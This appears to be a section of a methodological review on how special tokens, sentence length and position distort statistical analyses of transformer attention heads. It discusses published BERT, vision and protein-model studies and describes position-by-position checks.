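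The choice of definition of entropy has changed conclusions. In *Not All Tokens Learn Alike*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) grouped the tokens of a model's reasoning by the entropy of the attention they pay to earlier text. With raw entropy, the high-entropy tokens seemed to attend much farther back. With normalized entropy, the low-entropy tokens attended slightly farther back. The gap under raw entropy also shrank when Li and colleagues kept only the first 512 tokens of each response, which suggests that much of it came from position and length. Low-entropy tokens drew on fewer positions under every definition, so the entropy score was a sound measure of how concentrated attention was, but a poor guide to how far back it reached.

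Researchers can also hold the text fixed and vary only the length. *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures* (2026) takes each input from the end of a passage, so longer inputs only add earlier text, and always measures entropy from the same final 16 tokens. Most comparisons between two classes of sentences cannot do this, because the sentences differ in both length and content.

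Length can affect scores in ways that are hard to notice. AlMarri also tested features that summarize each attention matrix as a graph, and proved that the number of tokens can be recovered from two of them, a sum and a mean. Length is unlikely to explain much in that dataset, because a classifier that used only length did no better than one that always gave the same answer. But in any dataset where the classes differ in length, the features would give a classifier that information.

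### What the other scores suggest

In the worked example, the head's entropy is low in both classes, at 0.82 and 0.90 nats, compared with 2.48 for a uniform head over twelve tokens. Low entropy is usually read as focus, which is easily taken to mean selectivity, but entropy doesn't depend on which token receives the weight. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) treats this as an advantage, because entropy falls to near zero whenever a model puts all its attention on one position, and so reveals sinks that have moved away from the first token. It is a drawback for someone looking for specialized heads. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) notes that sink heads, heads in which each token attends to itself and heads that attend to the previous token all have similarly low row entropy.

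*Contribution Weights* (2026) reports an average attention entropy of 1.21 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with the first token included and 2.61 with it excluded. According to the split, a single row with those two values (in nats) would have about three-quarters of its weight on the first token. The averages cover many heads, so this is only a rough estimate of how large a boundary share is needed to turn broad attention into a low score.

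*Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* uses another kind of entropy, the Rényi entropy of order 2, which is minus the logarithm of the sum of the squared attention weights. Because the weights are squared, small ones add almost nothing to the sum. In the worked example, the ten content tokens together supply less than 0.1% of that sum in either class, so for a head like this one, the score effectively measures how attention divides between [CLS] and the final token.

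The head's largest weight is 0.70 in both classes, but a uniform head's would be only 0.083, so a ranking by average largest weight would still place this head high. In the translation models of Voita and colleagues, every head that consistently attends to a neighbouring word has an average largest weight above 0.8, and this score would not distinguish those heads from one that put 0.85 on [CLS]. The problem is worse in generative models. Su and colleagues cite a finding that in Llama and other widely used models, the first token often receives the maximum attention in 98% of heads. The largest weight in those models is mostly the weight on the first token.

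Mean distance makes the head look long-range. Take a head that attends only to the two end tokens, with the same division between them in every row. Averaged over all tokens, the distance to the first position is (n − 1)/2, and so is the distance to the last position, so the division does not matter:

D = (n − 1)/2

For a head that spreads its attention uniformly over all n tokens,

D = (n² − 1)/(3n)

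At n = 12, a head that attends only to the first token has a mean distance of 5.5, and a head that spreads its attention evenly has one of 4.0. In long inputs the first distance is about one and a half times the second. The head in the worked example scores 5.43 in class A and 5.39 in class B, so an analyst could report that it captures long-range relations and that these matter slightly more for class A. The gap between the two kinds of head is wider in a causal model, where attending only to the first token still gives a mean distance of (n − 1)/2, but spreading attention evenly over the visible tokens gives (n − 1)/4.

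These distances also grow almost in proportion to the length of the input. For a head that attends only to the two ends, increasing the content tokens from 10 to 20 raises the distance from 5.5 to 10.5. Someone comparing short and long sentences would see the head's "range" nearly double, even though it does the same thing in both.

*Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol* argues that combining entropy with distance reveals patterns that neither would show alone. It avoids the present problem by removing [CLS], which has no position in an image. If the special tokens stay in, however, a boundary head has low entropy and long distance, and so do some interesting heads. Vig and Belinkov found a head in layer 5 of GPT-2 that links words in repeated phrases. After they removed attention to the first token, it had the greatest mean distance of any head,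 14.2 tokens, and one of the lowest entropies, 0.41. Without that removal, a head that attends only to the first token could have similar values on both measures.

### Correcting for many tests

With 144 heads, the strict Bonferroni correction lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.05/144, or about 0.00035. At the sample sizes in the worked example, a head passes if its t is above about 3.6. The boundary head passes easily with a t of 15.7, and so does the length effect alone, with a t of 5.5.

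Correction guards only against chance differences, and the boundary head's difference is real. A second sample would very likely show it again, since we would expect t to be about 11 even with only 100 sentences per class. The mistake is to conclude from a difference in entropy that the head responds to the content of these sentences, which no p-value for entropy can support.

A test can use a stricter null hypothesis than "no difference". *The heads hypothesis* (Pande, Budhraja and colleagues, 2021) divides a BERT head's average attention to a chosen set of tokens by its average attention to all tokens, and gives the head a role only if the mean ratio is significantly above 3. On average, about 73% of heads in the paper were labelled delimiter heads, which attend to [CLS] and [SEP]. If the final token is [SEP], the method would correctly give the head in the worked example this label in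 both classes, because its ratio for special tokens is 5.8 in class A and 5.6 in class B.

However, the ratio also depends on input length. Two delimiters among 12 tokens must receive half of the attention to reach a ratio of 3, but two among 120 need only 5%. Pande and colleagues also found that only 1.8% of their p-values lay between 0.05 and 0.95, and took this as a sign that the test gives clear results. Another reason so few fell in that range is probably that they used 1,000 inputs per task. With that many inputs, a mean only slightly above or below the threshold is enough to push the p-value close to 0 or 1.

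### Steady heads and small differences

The t-statistic divides a difference by its uncertainty, which is smaller for a head that behaves almost identically in every sentence. Boundary heads tend to do so because the keys of [CLS] and [SEP] hardly vary, and the content tokens get so little attention weight that their arrangement can change the entropy only slightly.

Suppose a second head responds strongly to the words it is given. Its entropy differs by 0.30 nats between the classes, nearly four times the boundary head's difference, but varies from sentence to sentence with a standard deviation of 0.50. Its t is 6.0 and its d is 0.6, so the boundary head ranks above it on both measures. Cohen's d uses the same standard deviation as t, so it also favours heads whose entropy varies little, even though effect sizes are often recommended as a remedy for tiny p-values. Ranking by the raw difference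 in nats would reverse the order of these two heads, but it would still not show where either one attends.

With a standard deviation of 0.05 and 200 sentences per class, a difference of 0.018 nats is enough to pass the Bonferroni threshold. In class A, this corresponds to moving about 0.0045 of the attention from the final token to the content tokens. A slightly different mix of punctuation could plausibly cause that shift.

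When variation is low, a very small sample can be enough for a significant result. *Attention Function as an Intrinsic Inductive Bias* (2026) compares models that mix softmax and sigmoid heads in different proportions, using five training runs with different random seeds. In one comparison, the average entropy of the sigmoid heads fell by 0.05 nats, and a paired test on five pairs was significant. The standard deviation of the five differences must therefore have been no more than about 0.04 nats. The result is good evidence that the design changes entropy, but not that a change of 0.05 nats has any consequences.

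### Tokens as independent samples

A sentence of twelve tokens has twelve rows of attention, so 200 such sentences have 2,400. It is easy to test rows instead of sentences, particularly if the software stores one entropy value per token. But the rows of one sentence share the same tokens and length, and in a boundary head they are nearly identical.

If the rows within each sentence are identical, the standard deviation among rows is still 0.05, but the test divides it by √2,400 instead of √200. This makes every t-statistic too large by a factor of √12, or about 3.5. The t-statistic in the worked example rises from 15.7 to 54, and the one for the length effect rises from 5.5 to 19.

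The inflation exaggerates a real difference in these two heads, but it can also make heads with no class difference look significant. Such a head passes the ordinary 5% threshold whenever its correct t-statistic is above about 0.57, which happens by chance 57% of the time. If all 144 heads were like this, about 82 would pass instead of the expected seven. About 43 would pass even after the Bonferroni correction, because the correction relies on p-values that are already wrong. Rows in real heads are not identical, and the inflation is smaller when they vary more, so it is worst for heads that attend to the same boundary tokens from every position.

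Sentences are not always independent either. AlMarri measured the uncertainty of BERT's score of 0.55 on acceptability judgments for sentences from new sources. Resampling individual sentences gave a 95% interval of 0.464 to 0.623. Resampling whole sources (the linguistics publications the sentences came from) gave 0.290 to 0.673, which is more than twice as wide. The wider interval is rough, because there were only six sources and the largest supplied 210 of the 497 sentences. Still, the difference suggests that sentences from one source resemble each other, as sentences written from one template surely do. If all the class B sentences in an experiment come from a few templates, 200 sentences may contain little more information than the templates.

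The sample an analyst needs depends on the claim. An analyst needs many independent sentences to claim that a given head treats two kinds of sentence differently. But many sentences run through one model are not enough to claim that a training method produces such heads, so the comparison of softmax and sigmoid heads used separate training runs.

### Shares that must sum to one

Each row of attention sums to one, so a change in one weight must be offset by changes in others. In the worked example, the 0.02 fall in the final token's share and the 0.02 rise in the content share are the same change. The content share c equals 1 − s, where s is the boundary share, so t-tests on the two shares give the same statistic with opposite signs. A paper that reports both "less attention to boundary tokens" and "more attention to content" is therefore reporting the same finding twice.

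With more than two tokens, the constraint spreads over all of them. The weights sum to a constant, so the covariances of one token's weight with all the other weights must add up to minus its own variance:

Σ_{l≠j} Cov(A_ij, A_il) = −Var(A_ij)

Some negative correlation between tokens is therefore unavoidable, whatever the head does. Statisticians have long known this problem from data such as the percentages of minerals in a rock. They usually analyse the logarithms of ratios between the parts, an approach that goes back to John Aitchison's work in the 1980s.

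Attention weights alone don't show which scores changed. Softmax depends only on differences between scores, and these differences equal the logarithms of the ratios between weights. If the score of [CLS] is held fixed, the change in weights from class A to class B means that the scores of the content tokens rise by 0.41 and the score of the final token falls by 0.08. The same weights result if the content scores stay fixed while the score of [CLS] falls by 0.41 and that of the final token by 0.49. The weight on [CLS] stays at 0.70 in both cases, so it can't be used to tell whether the score of [CLS] changed.

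Now suppose that each content score rises by 0.41 from its class A value, while the scores for [CLS] and the final token stay the same. The content share increases from 0.040 to 0.059, the [CLS] share drops from 0.700 to 0.686, and the final token's share drops from 0.260 to 0.255. If the head's attention varies little enough across inputs, tests on all twelve columns will be significant, with the largest drop at [CLS]. That drop may still be worth investigating, since a change in boundary share can carry information, but here it results only from the uniform rise in content scores.

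## Published analyses affected by special tokens

No published study seems to report exactly the case in the worked example, where the top-ranked head attends mainly to [CLS] and the last tokens. This is only weak evidence that the case is rare, because researchers who find such a head probably drop it without comment. The closest parallel comes from medical imaging. In studies of language and proteins, special tokens have mostly been an obstacle, and the strength of a conclusion can depend on how researchers handled them, which the paper may describe in one sentence or omit.

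### A top-ranked head that attends to labels on X-rays

In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) searched for unusual heads in ViT-Base/16, an image model trained on ordinary photographs. The model cuts each image into 196 patches and, like BERT-base, has 144 heads. For each head, they computed the entropy, mean distance and largest weight of the attention from the CLS token to the patches. One head, L8H10, had a largest weight of 0.346, while no other head exceeded 0.124. It also had the lowest entropy, 2.88 nats, and the longest mean distance of any focused head.

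These scores would fit a head that picks out a small, distant detail. In the attention map for a chest X-ray, the largest weight fell on such a detail, a "D CLINO" stamp in the top-left corner. Muhumuza and Kalenzi then divided the average attention on the nine patches in that corner by the average on the 36 central patches, where the lungs are. The ratio exceeded 2, their threshold for a spurious response, in 123 of 200 X-rays. It averaged 57.5 in those X-rays and 0.77 in the rest.

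The ratio of 57.5 overstates the effect. In the flagged images, each corner patch received 1.64% of the attention on average, so the nine together received about 15%, compared with 4.6% if attention were spread evenly. The ratio is high mainly because the central patches received very little attention in many images. The significant difference in ratio between the two groups is not further evidence of the effect, because the ratio was used to define the groups.

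The better evidence comes from editing the images. When Muhumuza and Kalenzi filled the corner with texture copied from the surrounding tissue, attention to the lungs rose by a factor of 1.52 in the flagged images and barely changed in the others (a factor of 0.99). An earlier attempt with a plain grey square was less clear because the head attended to the square itself. The texture result is strong evidence that L8H10 responds to text in the corner. The same pattern appeared in 79% of 200 X-rays from a second collection.

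It is much less clear that the head affects diagnosis. The model was first trained on photographs, so the head's behaviour cannot have started as a shortcut for reading X-rays, although it persisted in 121 of the 123 flagged images after further training on X-rays. In a classifier fine-tuned on X-rays, removing the head changed 4.9% of predictions for flagged images and 5.2% for the others. Removing two more low-entropy heads raised these figures to 9.8% and 11.7%. Muhumuza and Kalenzi infer that other parts of the model carry the same information about the labels, but the results are equally compatible with a classifier that doesn't use that information.

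### Looking for grammar among separators

Studies that look for grammatical heads have a different problem, because a separator can receive more attention than the correct word. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Syntactic Probing Correctness and Robustness with Control Tasks*, ranked the heads of BERT-base and RoBERTa-base, a similar encoder, by how well they link pairs of words such as a verb and its subject. One of their methods uses the words with the highest attention weights as the head's predictions. They counted a prediction as correct if the right word was among the top three, because the highest weight often falls on [SEP] or punctuation.

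Suppose a head gives [SEP] a weight of 0.60, the full stop 0.25 and the correct word 0.05. It fails if only the top token counts but passes under the top-three rule. Passing seems right for a head like BERT's 8-10, which links objects to verbs but attends to [SEP] much of the time. The rule works less well when [CLS], [SEP] and the full stop take all three places, because the head then fails even if it ranks the words perfectly. A head can also pass when the correct word gets only slightly more weight than the other words, because the rule ignores the size of the weights.

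Ma and colleagues also ran two control tasks. In one, they made the sentence ungrammatical by changing the form of a word ("introduced legislation" became "introduction legislation"). In the other, they labelled unrelated words as a grammatical pair. They then lowered the rank of heads that scored well on these controls, in order to remove heads that had merely memorized which words often occur together. This should also lower the rank of degenerate heads, which should do no better on real pairs than on false ones.

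Without the controls, the rankings from the four methods agreed poorly; all rank correlations were below 0.38 for BERT and 0.49 for RoBERTa. The controls raised the correlations by at least 0.1 and improved the top five heads' accuracy on rare word pairs by about 9 points for BERT and 4 for RoBERTa. Together, the top-three rule and the controls protect the ranking reasonably well, but neither measures how much of a head's attention goes to separators.

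*Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* looked for attention to words that matter for the task, but reported that [CLS] attends mostly to [SEP] in the last layer. The paper also searched for heads that link subjects to verbs. The candidates turned out to be heads that attend to neighbouring tokens, which in English often include the related word.

Ramezani, Schilling and Krauss (2025), in *Analysis of argument structure constructions in the large language model BERT*, avoided single scores for whole heads. They used 2,000 sentences written by GPT-4, 500 for each of four constructions:

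| Construction | Example | Tokens in the template |
|---|---|---|
| Transitive | The baker baked a cake | 7 |
| Ditransitive | The teacher gave students homework | 7 |
| Caused-motion | The cat chased the mouse into the garden | 10 |
| Resultative | The chef cut the cake into slices | 9 |

For each head, the Fisher discriminant ratio measured how well the total attention to each kind of token separated the constructions. The ratio is the squared difference between two class means divided by the sum of the two variances. Objects had the highest ratios, followed by verbs and determiners. Subjects, [CLS] and [SEP] had no notable ratios.

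This is a counterexample to the idea that special tokens always dominate a comparison between classes. It is a little surprising, because sentence length alone should separate the constructions. A head that gives [SEP] a weight of 0.9 in every row would give it a total of 6.3 in a seven-token sentence and 9.0 in a ten-token one. Ramezani and colleagues may have summed attention only from the tokens that all four constructions share, which would largely remove the effect of length.

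Ramezani and colleagues kept the token types separate, so special tokens cannot explain their result for objects, but position might. In the transitive and ditransitive templates, the object is the last word before [SEP], whereas in the other two, another phrase follows it. They matched tokens by grammatical role, but this does not change where the object stands in the sentence. It is still unclear whether BERT's heads respond to the construction or to a word's position near the end of the sentence.

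The paper also shows that [CLS] can be informative even when attention to it gets a low score. From layer 2 onwards, a simple classifier could identify the construction from the [CLS] vector with more than 90% accuracy, apart from a slight dip in the middle layers, even though the amount of attention [CLS] received hardly differed between constructions. Rogers and colleagues similarly suggest that analyses of word-to-word attention may fail to find full syntactic trees because some of the information is in [CLS].

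### Attention to punctuation as text segmentation

Halevi, Tzach and colleagues (2025), in *Self-attention vector output similarities reveal how machines pay attention*, interpret attention to separators much more positively. They ran BERT-base on 128-token passages and found that attention in the last layers concentrates on separators within the text (full stops and commas, not [SEP]). They suggest that this pattern could offer a practical way to divide a text into segments by meaning.

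Clark and colleagues observed the same pattern but suggested that this attention is a no-op. Their evidence mostly concerns [SEP], so it does not rule out a different role for punctuation.

Halevi and colleagues examined the vectors that each head produces as well as the attention weights. They measured the similarity of every pair of output vectors by their dot product, then divided the resulting 128-by-128 table into blocks at the most attended punctuation marks. High similarities tended to fall inside blocks along the diagonal, that is, between tokens in the same stretch of text. More than a third of the highly similar pairs came from the same sentence. Since a passage contains three or four sentences, they concluded that the heads had learned to give higher similarity to pairs within a sentence.

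A third is too low a baseline for this conclusion. If the three sentences in a passage have 60, 40 and 28 tokens, two random tokens share a sentence 37% of the time. A head that attends more to nearby tokens would also exceed a third, even if sentence boundaries had no effect on it. In a text of 40-token sentences, two tokens ten places apart are in the same sentence about three-quarters of the time.

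Even if the heads respond to sentence boundaries, attention to full stops may not be much use for segmentation, because finding full stops doesn't require a language model. The proposal would be more convincing if BERT's attention marked changes of topic that punctuation does not, or still marked the boundaries after the punctuation was removed. Halevi and colleagues do not test their segments against boundaries marked by people, so the segmentation reading remains undetermined.

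Their paper also illustrates how averaging attention by position can hide attention to punctuation. When they added up attention maps over many passages, the punctuation columns disappeared and a diagonal of self-attention and attention to neighbours remained. Full stops fall in different places in different texts, so attention to them is spread across many columns. [CLS] is always first, so an average can still show attention to it while hiding equally strong attention to punctuation in the middle of the text.

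### Protein models with and without special tokens

Protein language models treat a protein as a sentence whose words are amino acids, and most add special tokens, as BERT does. Biologists hope that the amino acids that receive strong attention are the ones that matter for a protein's structure or function. A special token has no biological counterpart, so the results depend heavily on whether the analysis includes it.

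Vig, Madani and colleagues (2020), in *BERTology Meets Biology*, removed attention to special tokens from the start. They excluded [SEP] because of Clark and colleagues' no-op finding, and [CLS] because language modelling does not explicitly use it. Across 5,000 proteins, they kept only attention weights above 0.3 and measured what share of these linked two amino acids that touch when the protein folds but are at least six positions apart in the sequence. The share was 44.7% in one head of their main model, TapeBert, although such contacts make up only 1.3% of all pairs.

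They also shuffled the weights within each row and repeated the analysis. This controls particularly well for the problem in the previous section because it changes only which tokens receive the attention. In TapeBert, one head directed 98.3% of its counted attention to the amino acid proline, which makes up 4.6% of the data. After shuffling, no head directed more than 7.6% to proline. Glutamine was the only one of the 20 amino acids whose highest share in any head rose after shuffling (from 7.1% to 9.2%).

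The design therefore protects the main conclusion, that some heads link amino acids according to the protein's structure. But the 44.7% is a share of only the weights that passed the filter. A head needed just 100 such weights to qualify, or one for every 50 proteins, so it could otherwise attend almost entirely to [SEP] and still score highly. The figures don't measure how much of a head's total attention goes to protein structure.

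*Paying attention to attention* (Nayar, Tartici and Altman, 2025) is less clear about how it treats special tokens. The study used ESM-2, a protein language model with 33 layers, to find "high attention sites" in about 20,000 human proteins. For each layer, it averaged the attention matrices of all heads, summed each column and divided the sums by the largest. It then sorted these values and fitted two straight lines to them. The sites are the amino acids before the bend where the lines meet, in the layer where that bend is closest to a right angle. Ninety percent of the proteins had between one and nine sites.

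ESM-2 places a special token at each end of the protein, and Nayar and colleagues do not state in their methods section whether they removed these tokens. If they kept them and the tokens attracted much attention, the largest sum, by which all the others are divided, would come from a special token. The bend might then separate special tokens from amino acids rather than important amino acids from the rest.

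The special tokens appear to have been removed at some stage. The paper describes the matrices as having one row and column per amino acid, and the three sites in its main example, a digestive enzyme, are at positions 59, 142 and 200, none at an end. However, 1.38% of proteins have no site, although the procedure as described should always leave at least one value before the bend. This would happen if special tokens were included in the fitting and dropped afterwards, but there may be another reason.

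Either way, special tokens could hardly have produced the paper's main biological result. About 41% of the sites lie within 8 ångströms of the protein's active site, where the chemical reaction happens, compared with 4% of randomly chosen positions. A special token has no location in the folded protein, so it cannot be near the active site. Special tokens may still have influenced the choice of layer and the number of sites.

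Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ESM2_AMP*, compared models with and without special tokens at predicting whether two proteins interact. They cut each protein into ten segments, averaged ESM2's vectors within each segment and gave the 20 averages to a second, six-layer transformer as its tokens. Another version also received ESM2's vectors for the start ("cls") and end ("eos") tokens of both proteins, for a total of 24 tokens.

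In the larger version, attention to these four tokens was low in the first layers but exceeded attention to most segments by layers 5 and 6. Sun and colleagues suggest that the special tokens act as "sentence delimiters" that disrupt the connections between segments. As evidence, they point to lower performance on an independent test set of 2,407 protein pairs, where the results were mixed:

| Measure | Segments only | With special tokens |
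|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.776 | 0.767 |
| Precision | 0.712 | 0.701 |
| Recall | 0.924 | 0.926 |
| F1 score | 0.805 | 0.798 |
| Matthews correlation | 0.579 | 0.563 |
| AUC | 0.793 | 0.806 |

The drop in accuracy amounts to about 23 pairs. AUC, which measures how well a model ranks interacting pairs above non-interacting ones and doesn't depend on a cut-off, went up. The special tokens may have shifted the predictions relative to the cut-off without making the model worse at telling the two kinds of pair apart. In cross-validation on the main dataset, accuracy was slightly higher with the special tokens (0.979) than without them (0.978).

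Sun and colleagues also compared attention with integrated gradients, a method that estimates how much each input contributes to a prediction. The two agreed to some extent in the version without special tokens but were negatively correlated in the version with them. This fits the idea that special tokens make attention a worse guide to importance. However, the gradients came from a separate network trained on compressed versions of the same features, so they don't measure what the transformer relied on.

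The claim that special tokens disrupted the model is therefore unsettled. The "cls" and "eos" vectors have passed through all of ESM2's layers and could contain a summary of the whole protein, in which case attending to them would be sensible. This doesn't affect the paper's main biological finding, which comes from the version without special tokens. In that version, known functional regions made up an average of 58% of the most attended segment in correctly predicted interacting pairs, compared with 47% of the least attended segment.

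### Artefacts of distance, length and position

The first token can also distort measurements that don't concern particular heads. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) measured how attention weakens with distance in the generative models GPT-2, OPT-1.3B and two Llama models. They averaged the weights over all layers and heads at distances from 5 to 100 tokens and expressed each average as a percentage drop from the average at distance 5.

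In GPT-2, attention had dropped by 91% at a distance of 95 but by only 15% at 100. Attention at distance 100 was about 3.7 times as high as at distance 5 in the smaller Llama model, and about 2.6 times as high in OPT. Dangal and Shakya traced the anomaly to the attention sink, since some of the sampled pairs at exactly this distance had the first token as their target. If the first token receives half of the attention in GPT-2, such pairs would need to make up only about 3% of the pairs at that distance to produce the jump.

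The analysis excluded distance 100, so the anomaly there does not affect its description of how attention falls with distance. The anomaly was easy to notice because it affected a single point on a smooth curve. If the sampling had spread the pairs that caused it over all distances, the whole curve would have been higher and nothing would have looked wrong.

In the same paper, Dangal and Shakya report that entropy in OPT falls from 3.91 nats in layer 1 to 0.79 in layer 23, which they interpret as gradual refinement. This entropy covers all earlier positions, apparently including the first, so a growing attention sink there would also lower it. The measurement can't distinguish between the two explanations. Their main conclusion, that average attention is a poor guide to what a model uses, rests on other experiments. In one, they increased attention to function words and punctuation by 16–24%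 at a distance of five tokens, and the predictions of GPT-2 and the smaller Llama model did not improve.

Padding, the special tokens that bring short inputs up to a fixed length, can have a similar effect. *Self- and cross-attention accurately predicts metabolite–protein interactions* describes six heads of a model that predicts which small molecules bind to a protein. One head attended to the padding, and the paper interprets its output as a feature related to the length of the protein. This is plausible, because a shorter protein leaves more padding and length may well help with the prediction. But the paper bases its description on attention maps for four pairs, which is too few to establish how the model uses the head. A difference in this head's attention between two groups of proteins could simply reflect a difference in length.

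Attention to one end of a sequence can also be a response to content. *ProteinBERT* examines a protein model before and after fine-tuning it to detect signal peptides, short stretches at the start of some proteins that direct them to their destination. After fine-tuning, one head in the last layer attended more to the beginning of the sequence. In the example that had a signal peptide, attention increased most at the point where the cell cuts the peptide off. The paper shows only two proteins, so this is only an illustration. But a score that measured only attention near the start would not distinguish this head, which may have learned to detect signal peptides, from one that attends to the start regardless of content.

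## Checking a head position by position

An analyst can settle many doubts about a high-scoring head by looking at where it attends, which requires only the attention matrices used to compute the original score. A few of the checks below also require running the model again on altered text.

Position-by-position checks are best run on inputs that were not used to rank the heads. The top-ranked head out of 144 probably leads partly by chance, and the same inputs would reproduce that lead. *Counting on Thinking* (2026), which studies how language models weigh evidence from a stream of letters, uses some conversations to pick the heads that attend most to the letters and others to examine those heads' attention.

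### Position profiles

A position profile plots the average weight in each column of the attention matrix, with one curve per class. Because sentences differ in length, the analyst needs two versions, one counting from the first token and one counting back from the last. Suppose that sentence lengths range evenly from 8 to 20 tokens and that a head always gives the last token a weight of 0.26. Each position from 8 to 20 is then the last in one sentence out of 13, so counting from the start spreads the final token's weight into about 0.02 at each of those positions, which looks like broad attention to the second half of the sentence. Counting from the end shows a single spike of 0.26 at the last token.

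For the head in the worked example, the two plots would show tall spikes at both ends and a low, flat line between them. They would also show that the final token loses weight in class B while [CLS] does not. The error bars should reflect variation between sentences, because the rows within a sentence are not independent.

The boundary share, s, belongs next to the plot, preferably as a distribution rather than just a mean. A mean of 0.8 could come from a head that gives the boundary 0.8 in every row, or from a much more interesting head that gives all its attention to the boundary in four rows out of five and all of it to content in the fifth.

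A head with a uniformly high boundary share can still attend precisely to content. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) makes this point about models that process images and text. The object it considers covers only 0.3% of the image, so a head that gives 80% of its image attention to sinks could still attend to the object at more than 50 times the uniform level. Such heads actually attended to it at a tenth of that level, while heads that gave sinks less than half of their image attention reached 10 to 30 times the uniform level. In these models, a high sink share was therefore a good sign that a head did not locate objects, but showing this required measuring attention to the object separately.

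Profiles are much worse at showing attention to content than attention to the ends. A head that always attends to the verb attends to different positions in different sentences, so averaging by position spreads its attention out, just as it hid BERT's attention to full stops in Halevi and colleagues' study. A flat middle section therefore doesn't show that the head fails to attend to content. An analyst interested in a particular word can compute a third profile with the sentences aligned on that word.

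A token's identity can mislead too. Luger and colleagues found a head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a" earlier in the text. An earlier head had copied information about Zambia, where the story took place, into the vector of that "a". When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention weight fell from 0.87 to 0.08. On a profile or an attention map, the head would have seemed to attend to a meaningless function word.

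### Removing the boundary columns

The next check is to delete the boundary columns, divide the remaining weights in each row by their sum and repeat the test. Let e_j be token j's score before the softmax and B the set of boundary tokens. For any content token, the softmax denominator cancels, which leaves

A_j / (1 − s) = exp(e_j) / Σ_{l∉B} exp(e_l)

The right-hand side is exactly what softmax would return if the boundary tokens had scores of −∞, which is the usual way to mask a token. *WISH* (Wahba, Iyengar and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of masking to define how much a head's attention to an image matters for the next word. Its formula for estimating the effect contains the same factor, 1/(1 − s), where s is the share of attention on the masked tokens.

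Renormalised weights therefore show how the head would distribute its attention if the boundary tokens were masked in that head alone. The queries and keys still come from earlier layers, where every token could attend to [CLS] and [SEP], so the weights do not show how the head would attend if those tokens were removed from the whole model.

In the worked example, the content weights of 0.004 and 0.006 both become 0.1. The entropy is then ln 10 in both classes, and the significant difference disappears. When that happens, the original difference came from how attention was divided among the boundary tokens or between them and the content. If a difference remains, attention among the content tokens differs between the classes, though perhaps only because the sentences differ in length.

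Renormalising also removes any change in the content share, c, so a difference that disappears may still have been a response to content. The analyst should therefore test c separately.

Renormalising also magnifies errors. At c = 0.04, it multiplies every content weight, and any noise in it, by 25. If the software saved the weights to three decimal places, a rounding error of up to 0.0005 grows to as much as 0.0125, an eighth of a renormalised weight of 0.1. At c = 0.001, the factor is 1,000. Without the value of c, readers cannot tell whether a renormalised result describes most of a head's attention or a tiny remainder.

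The order of averaging and normalising matters here as well. Suppose a head that links objects to verbs gives content a share of 0.90 in the object's row and 0.02 in each of nine other rows. Renormalising each row before averaging gives the nine rows in which the head does almost nothing 90% of the influence on the result. Summing the content weights across rows and dividing once gives the object's row 0.90/1.08, or 83%, of the influence. *Counting on Thinking* uses the second order, averaging raw attention over the selected heads before normalising over the letters.

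Removing only the columns for special tokens leaves the closing full stop, which may have attracted nearly as much attention as [SEP] and would then dominate the remaining attention. Running the test with one and then two final tokens removed shows whether the full stop affects the result.

Some researchers keep the boundary tokens but reset their weights. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) uses attention to weight each token of a response when training a model on human preferences. To keep the attention sink from dominating the calculation, it gives the first few tokens of an n-token response the average weight, 1/n, and rescales the others so that the weights still sum to 1. If this method were used to compare classes, the boundary tokens' share would depend only on sentence length, so a difference in length between the classes could still produce a difference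 in the score.

Another option is to split the data by whether the head attends strongly to the sink. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) separates heads and samples in which the first token is among the most attended tokens from those in which it is not. It warns that the two groups are not matched and may differ systematically in other ways. Keeping only sentences with a low boundary share carries the same risk, since these may be longer or have unusual punctuation.

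### Matching sentence length

Removing the boundary columns makes differences in length more visible. If a head spreads its attention evenly over m content tokens, its content entropy is ln m, so going from 10 to 20 content tokens raises it by 0.69 nats. With the boundary tokens included and c fixed at 0.04, the same change raised total entropy by only 0.028 nats.

Dividing by ln m fully corrects this for an even spread, which then scores 1 at every length, but it does not work for every head. A head that always splits its attention equally among three words would drop from 0.48 to 0.37 as m goes from 10 to 20. Individual weights also change with length. *Limitations of Normalization in Attention Mechanism* (2025) shows that they shrink roughly in proportion to 1/n as the input length n grows, unless the query and key vectors are large enough to keep attention concentrated.

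The safest solution is to pair each sentence in one class with a sentence in the other that has the same number of tokens, and run a paired test. Matching word counts is not enough, because two sentences of eight words can have different numbers of tokens. Padding the shorter sentences does not help, since the model normally masks the padding. Matching the closing punctuation also helps if the classes differ in it.

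When there are too few sentences to match, the analyst can include length in a regression:

score = a + b · class + g · length

and test whether b differs from zero. This assumes a straight-line relationship. For the class A head in the worked example, if its query–key scores stay fixed, the entropy is 0.82, 0.93 and 1.04 nats with 10, 15 and 20 content tokens, which is very close to a straight line. But continuing that line to 100 content tokens would give 2.80 nats, while the true value is 2.37. A regression over a wide range of lengths therefore needs a curve, and the curve can differ from head to head.

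Neither method helps if every sentence in one class is longer than every sentence in the other, because the data then contain no comparison at equal length and the regression coefficient depends entirely on the assumed curve. Adjusting for length can also remove part of the real difference. Caused-motion sentences such as "The cat chased the mouse into the garden" are longer than simple transitive ones because they contain an extra phrase, so the adjustment would shrink the effect measured for a head that responds to that phrase.

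### Baselines

The simplest baseline is to shuffle the class labels among the sentences, recompute the test statistic for all 144 heads and record the largest value. After a thousand repetitions, the 95th percentile of these maxima gives a threshold that accounts for the number of heads and the correlations between them. If the sentences come from a few templates, the labels should be shuffled between whole templates instead of individual sentences. Like the other corrections for many tests, this guards only against chance, so the boundary head in the worked example would still pass.

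Shuffling the content is a more informative test of such a head. The analyst leaves the special tokens and closing punctuation in place, shuffles the words between them, and runs the model again. This keeps the length and vocabulary the same. If the class difference remains, the head does not need the sentence structure to produce it. Replacing the words with random ones removes the original vocabulary as well.

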